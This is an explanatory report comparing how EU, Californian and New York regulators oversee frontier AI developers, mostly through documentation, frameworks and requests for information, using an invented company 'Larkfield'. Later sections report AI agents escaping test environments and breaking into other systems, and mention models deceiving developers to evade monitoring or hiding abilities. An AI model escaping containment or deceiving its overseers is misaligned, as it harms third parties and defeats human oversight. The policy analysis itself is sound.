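# Why regulators of frontier AI models often act on structural compliance rather than on model performance

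## What is the difference between checking a developer's compliance and checking its model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question, and that other companies can build products on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. Few companies train such models. These developers ("providers" in EU law) include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are among the best known, as well as Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and several Chinese firms.

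Legislators mostly decide which developers or models a law covers by the computing power used in training, or by the developer's revenue or spending. The European Union applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models, those for models with "systemic risk", to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, which adds that the figure is under review. Brundage and colleagues explain that such measures are easier to administer than measures of capability, and that companies can predict whether the law will cover them. But computing power is a rough guide to capability. Developers now get much of a model's ability from further training by trial and reward, and from letting the model compute for longer when it answers, and a count of the computing power used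 in the first round of training leaves out both. So the choice between checking records and checking the model arises in deciding whom a law covers, before anyone asks whether a developer has broken it.

A regulator is a public body that can legally require things of a developer and punish it for refusing. In the EU, the European Commission does this through its AI Office. In California, the attorney general enforces SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models. A regulator can examine what a developer has filed, published or signed, what people inside the company did, or the model itself.

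Structural compliance means meeting duties that an official can check without running the model: registration, documentation, published policies and signed statements. Registration is the simplest case. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database where developers would enter each model's size, its training data, the computing power used and the results of their own tests. The proposal includes fines for developers that fail to register, but no licence requirement or mandatory safety standard. An official could therefore penalise a missing entry without judging whether the model is dangerous.

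Substantive assessment means judging what a model does, or what risk it poses, against a criterion in the law. This differs from ranking models by capability, since a model can top every ranking and still fail the criterion. Substantive assessment is also not the exact opposite of checking structural compliance, because an expert who reads a developer's test results and concludes that the risk is too high has made a substantive assessment from documents alone.

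### Three ways to write a rule

How deeply a regulator needs to look depends partly on how the legislator wrote the rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

A rule that prescribes means applies at the acting stage. For example, a building code may name the grade of steel for a beam, and the inspector checks the steel. A performance standard fixes the result and leaves the method to the firm. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) mentions the braking test for cars, which a car has to pass whether or not its brakes use AI. To run that test, the inspector needs a car and a test track.

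Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the firm to analyse its own risks, plan for them and document the result. The standard example is HACCP (Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points), a food safety scheme that the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to follow since 1996. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, a processor lists the hazards at each step in the plant and identifies the points at which it can control them. The processor, not the department, then sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check, and writes down what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit.

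Inspectors can enforce a management-based rule by reading the processor's plan, going through its records, or taking their own samples of the meat. The processor does not need advance approval, but it breaks the rules if its plan falls short of the requirements or if it ships contaminated food. Inspection under such a rule can therefore be very shallow or very deep.

Coglianese and Crum see management-based rules becoming the main approach to regulating AI. They favour this mainly because general-purpose models have too many uses for a uniform test to cover. In practice, a regulator must then decide how much to check beyond the developer's plan.

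### One duty, four questions

Larkfield, an invented developer, wants to release a model that is highly skilled with software. The law requires Larkfield to "assess and mitigate" the risk that the model helps with cyberattacks. (The verbs come from Article 55 of the EU AI Act.) Larkfield sends the regulator a sixty-page assessment, in which it reports that the model solved 30 of the 200 hacking exercises its staff gave it and that a filter now blocks 99% of malicious requests. The company promises to repeat the exercises after every major update and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable.

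The regulator could put four questions to this, each deeper than the one before.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | A possible finding against Larkfield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the assessment exist? | The document, its date, a signature | Larkfield filed late, or not at all |
| Is it complete? | The document, the law's list of contents, and a reader who knows how to test for hacking ability | The exercises left out tools that attackers use |
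| Did Larkfield follow it? | Test logs, release records, interviews with staff, sometimes the running product | Two major updates went out without new exercises |
| Is the model safe enough? | The model, competent tests of it, and a standard for "enough" | The model gives attackers more help than the law tolerates |

A clerk can check in a few minutes whether the document exists, and Larkfield would have trouble disputing the result. But a sixty-page document about the wrong risk would pass this check.

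Checking that a document is complete is more of the same work if the regulator looks only at the headings. The law asks for a section on testing, and Larkfield has written one. Judging the quality of that section takes expertise. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", so the person checking has to know what the state of the art is. Suppose Larkfield's staff typed each exercise into a chat window and took the first reply. A real attacker would connect the model to software that lets it run code, read the error and try again, and with that help the model might solve 90 exercises instead of 30. A specialist would notice this weakness by reading the section, without access to the model, but a clerk with a checklist would mark the section as complete.

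To find out whether Larkfield did what it promised, the regulator has to get inside the company. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, work out how an outside reviewer could do this for a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets its own risk thresholds and says what it will do when a model reaches them. They sort the evidence into four tiers:

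- structural: organisation charts, board minutes, published documents, signed statements by management
- procedural: internal reports, descriptions of processes, approval emails
- operational: staff interviews, attendance at meetings, watching a process from start to finish
- technical: test results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests of the model

They warn that a reviewer who stops at the structural tier may not notice that practice has drifted from policy. At Larkfield, the board minutes might record the promise to repeat the exercises, but a reviewer would have to check the logs to see whether anyone had.

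Homewood and colleagues also show how a reviewer can turn a vague promise into yes-or-no items. Their mock example starts from the aim that a developer's safety case, its argument that the model is safe, should stay accurate after release. The items include naming two people to monitor the case, meeting after each release and reviewing threats every quarter. These items make the check workable, but a developer could satisfy all of them with a model that should never have been released, because they cover the upkeep of the safety case and not its quality. The paper therefore distinguishes a compliance review, which establishes whether the company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which establishes whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk.

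Whether the model is safe enough is the hardest of the four, because the regulator needs both a measurement that people can trust and a threshold to compare it with. The regulator could run or commission its own exercises, and it would also want to know how much help an attacker already gets from free tools, since the model's contribution is whatever it adds to that. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, asks "Exactly how safe is safe enough?", and the statutes leave much of the answer open. California goes further than most by defining the harm. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property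 damage, in a single incident. One route it covers is a cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Because the definition gives no figure for the probability of the damage, an official who knew for certain that Larkfield's model solves 90 exercises out of 200 would still have to decide whether that amounts to a "material" risk.

### Why the middle questions belong to neither side

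Whether a developer has a safety plan is clearly a structural question, and whether its model is safe is clearly a substantive one. Whether the plan is complete and whether the developer follows it are harder to classify, and much of frontier AI law concerns these two questions.

A duty to run tests is a duty about process. The developer must run them, but the law does not require a particular result, and the regulator need not test anything itself. Under Recital 114 of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, the provider is responsible for the testing and may use its own staff or independent outsiders. If Larkfield ran no tests, the absence of logs would be strong evidence of a breach. If it ran weak tests, the regulator would have to say what a proper test would have looked like, which would be hard without a view of what the model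 might do in an attacker's hands. Enforcing the same article can therefore involve checking records or arguing about the model, depending on the breach.

A ban on false statements applies to what a developer writes, but enforcing it can require testing the model. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own framework, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Larkfield claims that its filter blocks 99% of malicious requests, and nothing else in the file contradicts this. An outside tester then sends the model 1,000 malicious requests, and 300 get through. The regulator can now pursue Larkfield for the statement without deciding whether the model is safe enough, but it needed a test to learn that the statement was false. Larkfield may reply that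 its own staff used a different mix of requests, which would make the dispute about test methods. If an employee had handed over an internal memo giving the true figure as 70%, the regulator could have made the same case from documents alone.

The legal name of a breach therefore reveals little about how closely the regulator examined the model. A penalty for "misleading documentation" might be based on a wrong date or on months of testing. The evidence the regulator used is what shows whether it checked the model.

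A claim also has to be specific before anyone can show it to be false. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, from evaluation, which measures a property of a model or a company. In January 2026, they found that outside assessors did little verification, partly because developers had made few claims precise enough to verify. They describe statements about the effectiveness of safeguards as often vague. A tester can check the claim "blocks 99% of malicious requests", but a cautious legal department will prefer "robust protections against misuse", which is too vague to test.

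### Regulators and testing institutes

Some governments do test frontier models, though often through bodies that are not regulators. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this work has found safety problems that developers then fixed. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI has far fewer resources. Neither can fine a developer or order a model off the market. Developers take part voluntarily and have considerable power to negotiate the terms. Brundage and colleagues see a risk in this arrangement for outside assessors generally, because those who want access to the next model have a reason to avoid findings that might lead the developer to exclude them.

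An institute of this kind might be best able to discover that Larkfield's filter lets through 300 in 1,000 requests. It could tell Larkfield, which would probably want to know. Only a regulator could impose a penalty, and it would need the institute's evidence or its own.

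## What can the EU demand of a developer, and what has it done so far?

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Developers of general-purpose models have had to meet their duties under it since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could only talk to a developer that fell short. It gained the power to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 without moving this date. The Commission has therefore been able to enforce these duties for only a few months, and it has so far used few of its powers.

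### What developers owe

The Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidelines, a model falls into the lower tier if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations. The upper tier, for models with systemic risk, starts at 10^25.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties that apply in both tiers. A developer must:

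- write technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and keep it up to date
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office

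Developers who release a model openly, including its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds), are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

According to the European Commission's summary, a developer in the upper tier must also notify the Commission of the model, evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep its cybersecurity adequate. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control over a model.

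The four questions the regulator could ask about Larkfield's assessment also apply to these duties. The table gives the deepest question each duty raises.

| Duty | Who owes it | Deepest question | Evidence that would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint an EU representative | Developers based outside the EU | Does it exist? | The appointment |
| Notify the Commission of the model | Developers of systemic-risk models | Does it exist? | The notice, its date, and the computing power used in training |
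| Write technical documentation | All, except for some open models | Is it complete? | The file, the Act's list of contents, and a reader who understands testing |
| Inform companies that build on the model | All, except for some open models | Is it complete? | The information, and a customer who has relied on it |
| Publish a summary of training content | All | Is it complete? | The summary and the template, or the training data if its accuracy is in doubt |
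| Adopt a copyright policy | All | Did the developer follow it? | Records of what the developer collected |
| Evaluate the model | Developers of systemic-risk models | Did the developer follow it? | Test logs, and a specialist to judge the tests |
| Report serious incidents | Developers of systemic-risk models | Did the developer follow it? | System logs, or a source outside the company |
| Keep cybersecurity adequate | Developers of systemic-risk models | Is it good enough? | A competent attempt to break in |
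| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Developers of systemic-risk models | Is the model safe enough? | The model, competent tests of it, and a standard for "enough" |

Only the last duty requires the regulator to judge whether the model itself is safe. The one above it requires it to judge how good the company's defences are. A regulator could enforce the other duties without forming a view of the model's risk, although it would often need specialists and access to internal records.

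Article 53 also affects where an investigation starts. The developer must keep its technical documentation ready and give it to the AI Office "upon request", but does not have to file it when releasing the model. The AI Office may therefore not see the main document the law requires until it makes a request, which need not mean that it suspects anything.

The duty to report incidents is the hardest of the record-based duties to police. An official can check that a report arrived on time and covers what it should, but if a developer never reports an incident, the official has to learn of it some other way.

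### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The duties are stated briefly and in general terms, and a voluntary document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, fills in the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all developers of general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security concerns only those whose models pose systemic risk.

Under Article 53, a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write to support an EU law. It would give a developer more than the Code does, because a developer that meets it is legally presumed to comply with whatever the standard covers. A developer that does not sign the Code has the same duties, but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

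*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice. Meta did not sign it. xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the duties on documentation and copyright.

Signing the Code also affects how closely the Commission scrutinizes a developer. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission uses its guidelines to promise signatories increased trust and to warn other developers to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. If the Commission fines a developer, it must take the developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

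The Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the safety and security chapter, the developer sets its own criteria, writes them into its safety framework and justifies them to the AI Office. Suppose Larkfield signs the Code, and its framework treats a model as too dangerous to release if it solves more than half of the 200 hacking exercises. If Larkfield released a model that solved 120, the AI Office could point to Larkfield's own framework. To object to a model that solved 90, the AI Office would have to argue that Larkfield's threshold was too high, and the Act contains no figure to support that argument. A signatory's framework therefore makes it easier to check whether the developer followed its own rules, but judging whether the model is safe enough remains about as hard as before.

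### From a request to a recall

Larkfield has told the AI Office that its filter blocks 99% of malicious requests, and the AI Office doubts this figure. The Act gives the Commission several powers to check it and respond.

It would normally begin with a request for information, under the rules set out on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission may ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Its letter must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with Larkfield before sending the letter. Larkfield's lawyers may write the reply, but Larkfield remains responsible for its contents. The AI Office could use such a request to obtain the filter's test logs and the list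 of malicious requests that Larkfield's staff tried.

The AI Office may also evaluate the model itself, after consulting the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so. The first is to assess whether a developer complies, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

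Only the first ground requires the AI Office to ask for information beforehand. If Larkfield's model poses systemic risk, Article 92 would let the AI Office evaluate the model directly, and the words "in particular" suggest that it would not need an alert from the panel either. Christoph describes the powers as "designed to escalate in sequence", which fits how the Commission uses them better than it fits the second ground.

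To evaluate a model, the Commission may request access through an API, the interface that lets other software send the model requests and receive its answers, or through other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets it ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission may require it to switch off logging that would show what the testers did. The logging rule would matter at Larkfield, where engineers who could watch the test requests arrive could adjust the filter to block them.

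This regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained its powers. So the EU now has the legal power to test a frontier model about as thoroughly as the company that built it.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, choosing them from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through a tender. Before appointing an expert, it must consider their links to developers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but cannot veto one. Qualified experts may be hard to find, as Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as very thin.

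The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three things the Commission can tell a developer to do. The first is to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 covers the EU representative). The second is to implement mitigation measures, but only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The third is to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make these binding and close the matter, a procedure that Christoph compares to settlements in EU competition cases.

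The first of these measures does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate the model and mitigate its risks. If Larkfield never published its training summary, the Commission could order it to do so simply because the summary was missing. If Larkfield's filter were too weak, the Commission could order a better one only after running its own evaluation. The law's requirement for a substantive assessment makes it harder to act on the model without making it harder to act on the paperwork.

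The Commission can act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Under the implementing regulation, it can then order interim measures, and even keep a model off the market. It needs a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination, but the regulation does not require an evaluation first.

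### What a fine can be for

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a developer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or up to €15 million if that turnover was below €500 million. If Larkfield took in €2 billion last year, it could be fined up to €60 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

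The Commission can impose such a fine if a developer has, intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- failed to answer a request for information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failed to carry out a measure under Article 93
- failed to give access for an evaluation

Christoph reports a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request or refusing access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The figures may come from Article 99, which, according to a law firm's article on the legal news site Mondaq, sets them as the penalty for operators of AI systems who mislead the authorities.

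So Larkfield would face the same maximum fine for an incomplete answer about its filter as for a filter that left the public in danger. The actual fines would probably differ, since the Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. But the case about the filter itself would take the Commission much more work. It could show that an answer was incomplete by comparing it with the question and with whatever else it knew. To prove that Larkfield had done too little about a systemic risk, it would need a defensible account of the risk and of how much Larkfield should have done.

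Either case would go through the same procedure. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the Commission's file. If the developer goes to court, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A finding about a model's behaviour would therefore have to withstand scrutiny from lawyers and technical experts who are well placed to find its flaws.

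The Commission loses little by asking for documents first. It has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. It also does not have to open formal proceedings before using its powers under Articles 91 to 93.

### The first requests

The AI Office had been questioning developers informally for a year when it gained these powers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office had received information from the developers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers if they are not enough. Starting with dialogue is therefore partly a policy choice.

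In these dialogues, the EU may be checking more than paperwork. An AI Office specialist could go through a developer's test results with its staff and persuade them to test more rigorously. That would be a substantive assessment, but no decision or penalty would record it. The Commission has described the dialogues only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

The AI Office had few people for the work. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Those two teams together are smaller than the technical staff of the UK's AISI, which has no enforcement role. The Commission had asked for another 38 staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few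 developers with the most capable models, and that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years".

When its powers began, the AI Office also opened channels for others to send it evidence. People who work with developers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain that its developer has breached Articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. These channels could help expose the breaches that a developer's own documentation is least likely to reveal, such as unreported incidents or a copyright policy that nobody follows.

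The AI Office appears to have sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while the Mondaq article gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably more reliable, because he quotes the title of the letters and his firm represents EU model developers of the kind that received them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote over the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

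The requests included one set of questions on safety and security, including independent testing of models and monitoring after release, and another on copyright and the public summaries of training content. Mätzler describes additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, which fits the Act's two tiers.

Sources differ on which companies the reported total includes. On 1 September, the Commission said that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The regulatory news service MLex gives the same number for safety, security and training requests together, with the companies spread across the United States, Europe and Asia. The Mondaq article uses the number only for companies that received the copyright questions. The Commission's own figure covers all the requests and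 is safer to use. The difference may be small in practice, since few companies build models advanced enough to receive the safety questions.

A model developer that ignored the letter would have risked the full 3% fine, even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Mondaq article says that a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it is discussing requests about AI systems, the finished products built on models. For those, a separate article of the Act distinguishes simple requests from requests by formal decision, but Article 91, which governs models, does not. It states that the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

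The two sets of questions differed in depth. According to the Mondaq article, the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published their training summaries nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Checking whether a summary is missing is about as close to a pure check of structural compliance as the Act allows, because anyone with a web browser can do it. However, a missing summary proves a breach only if the model is recent enough. According to another entry in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that they placed on the market before August 2025.

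The safety questions went further, since they concerned what the developers did and not only whether they had a policy. Virkkunen later said that the Commission had asked the largest companies what they had in place, how they had used external experts to test their models, and how they monitored the models after release. (She described external testing as an obligation under the Act, although Recital 114 also allows testing by a developer's own staff.) The Commission still relied on the developers' own accounts, though, and nothing in the public descriptions of the requests suggests that it asked for access to a model.

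### Incidents that the Commission read about in the press

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own by using software) from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 6 November, the Commission's AI Office sent both companies further questions about these incidents. Virkkunen disclosed this to four journalists in Lisbon the following week, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, in the Portuguese outlet ECO. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and what had happened in Europe.

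Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

Her remarks point to two weaknesses in a system that relies on developers' reports. A developer may leave out an incident it knows about, which is a breach the Commission can punish once it finds out. Or the developer may not know about the incident, in which case its report can be honest but wrong. A request for information can uncover a deliberate omission if the developer answers truthfully, but it does much less to uncover incidents the developer hasn't noticed. Finding those would require searching the system logs or testing how the agents tend to behave when nobody is watching them closely.

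The November questions are also hard to classify as either structural or substantive regulation. They concern what models did, and the number and seriousness of the incidents are directly relevant to whether a developer has controlled a systemic risk. But the evidence would again be the developer's written answers. Whether the questions lead to a substantive assessment depends on what the AI Office's specialists do with those answers, and in November they were still analysing the replies to the first round.

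The Commission has been preparing to rely less on what developers tell it. In September, the German trade site etailment, citing the technology news service Heise, reported that the Commission was setting up its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. The Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but would not discuss details or particular models. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford whose work includes model testing and evaluation, as its lead scientific adviser. He and the 60-member scientific panel give the AI Office some of the expertise it would need to evaluate models.

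Virkkunen, asked in Lisbon what might come next, said that the first steps are always requests for information and that the Commission could also open investigations. By early December 2026, no evaluation under Article 92, formal proceeding or fine against a developer of general-purpose models appears to have become public. The Commission could have begun an evaluation without announcing it, since neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires an announcement.

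Four months is a short time to judge a regulator. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under that law within months of the rules taking effect, and none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. By that measure, it is unremarkable that the Commission has issued no fines under the AI Act, and only slightly more telling that it has opened no proceedings. It may not have run any evaluations because in September it was still building the facilities for them.

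## Do regulators in the United States and China do the same?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so the closest equivalents are state laws in California and New York. Both deal mainly with what developers put in writing and whether they follow it. China requires tests with pass marks before a service opens to the public, but those tests mostly concern the content of a model's answers.

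### California's law on frontier models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Most of the bill's duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million.

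A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it applies safeguards, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The law doesn't say where the thresholds should lie or how well the safeguards should work. One of the ten subjects is the use of outside assessors, but on a literal reading a developer might satisfy this requirement by explaining that it uses none.

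Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report. Smaller developers must give only a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must keep the full text for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

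Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The legislature defined these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". An AI agent could therefore break into another company's servers without its developer having to report the incident under SB 53.

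Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The law lists four grounds:

- failing to publish or send a required document that meets the law's terms
- making a materially false or misleading statement
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with one's own framework

The list does not include releasing a model that is too dangerous. The maximum penalty is also low for companies of this size. Larkfield would have to commit dozens of violations in California to face penalties close to its maximum EU fine.

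SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Such an employee could tell the attorney general that a developer had skipped a test described in its published report.

### New York's RAISE Act

Much of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53 word for word, including the definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

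New York requires somewhat more detail and sets tighter deadlines. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects and must report an incident within 72 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules and add reporting requirements. However, the final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

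New York's main addition is registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it at least every two years. The new office can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. It will also publish a list of the developers that have filed.

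This is the only provision in the Act that forbids a company to operate a frontier model, and it depends entirely on a form. The version New York legislators passed in 2025 went further and prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment repealed that text before it took effect and put nothing similar in its place.

The table places the duties in the two states on the same scale as the EU's.

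| Duty | California | New York | Deepest question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File a disclosure statement | Not required | Every two years, or sooner after certain changes | Does it exist? |
| Publish a safety framework | Ten subjects | The same ten, "in detail" | Is it complete? |
| Publish a transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | The same | Is it complete? |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Is it complete? |
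| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Did the developer follow it? |
| Comply with the published framework | Yes | Yes | Did the developer follow it? |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Depends on the statement |

No duty in either state directly concerns whether the model is safe enough. A regulator can address that question only through something the developer has written.

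### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels. OpenAI did this without definitive evidence that the model reached that level, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company's safety report on the model.

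The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged within days that the release broke SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

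OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify the meaning. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests while it developed better ones.

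The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the wording was ambiguous.

If the framework required the safeguards for every High model, the attorney general would only have to show that they were missing to win a case over this release. He could prove this from OpenAI's own records, without showing that GPT-5.3-Codex endangered anyone. Under a law that binds a developer to its framework, a case therefore depends on whether the company did what it said it would do rather than on whether its model is safe.

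That works only if the promise does not depend on the model's abilities. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the attorney general would have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it cannot measure definitively. He would need tests of the model and experts to defend them, just as he would under a law that set a safety standard directly.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks has no such exception. OpenAI's point about ambiguity would therefore help it more against a claim that it had misled the public than against a claim that it had left out a safeguard, although a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

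A developer can also change its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish and justify a material change, but nobody has to approve the change. Larkfield could raise its threshold for a dangerous model, explain why, and lawfully release a model that its old framework would have stopped. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

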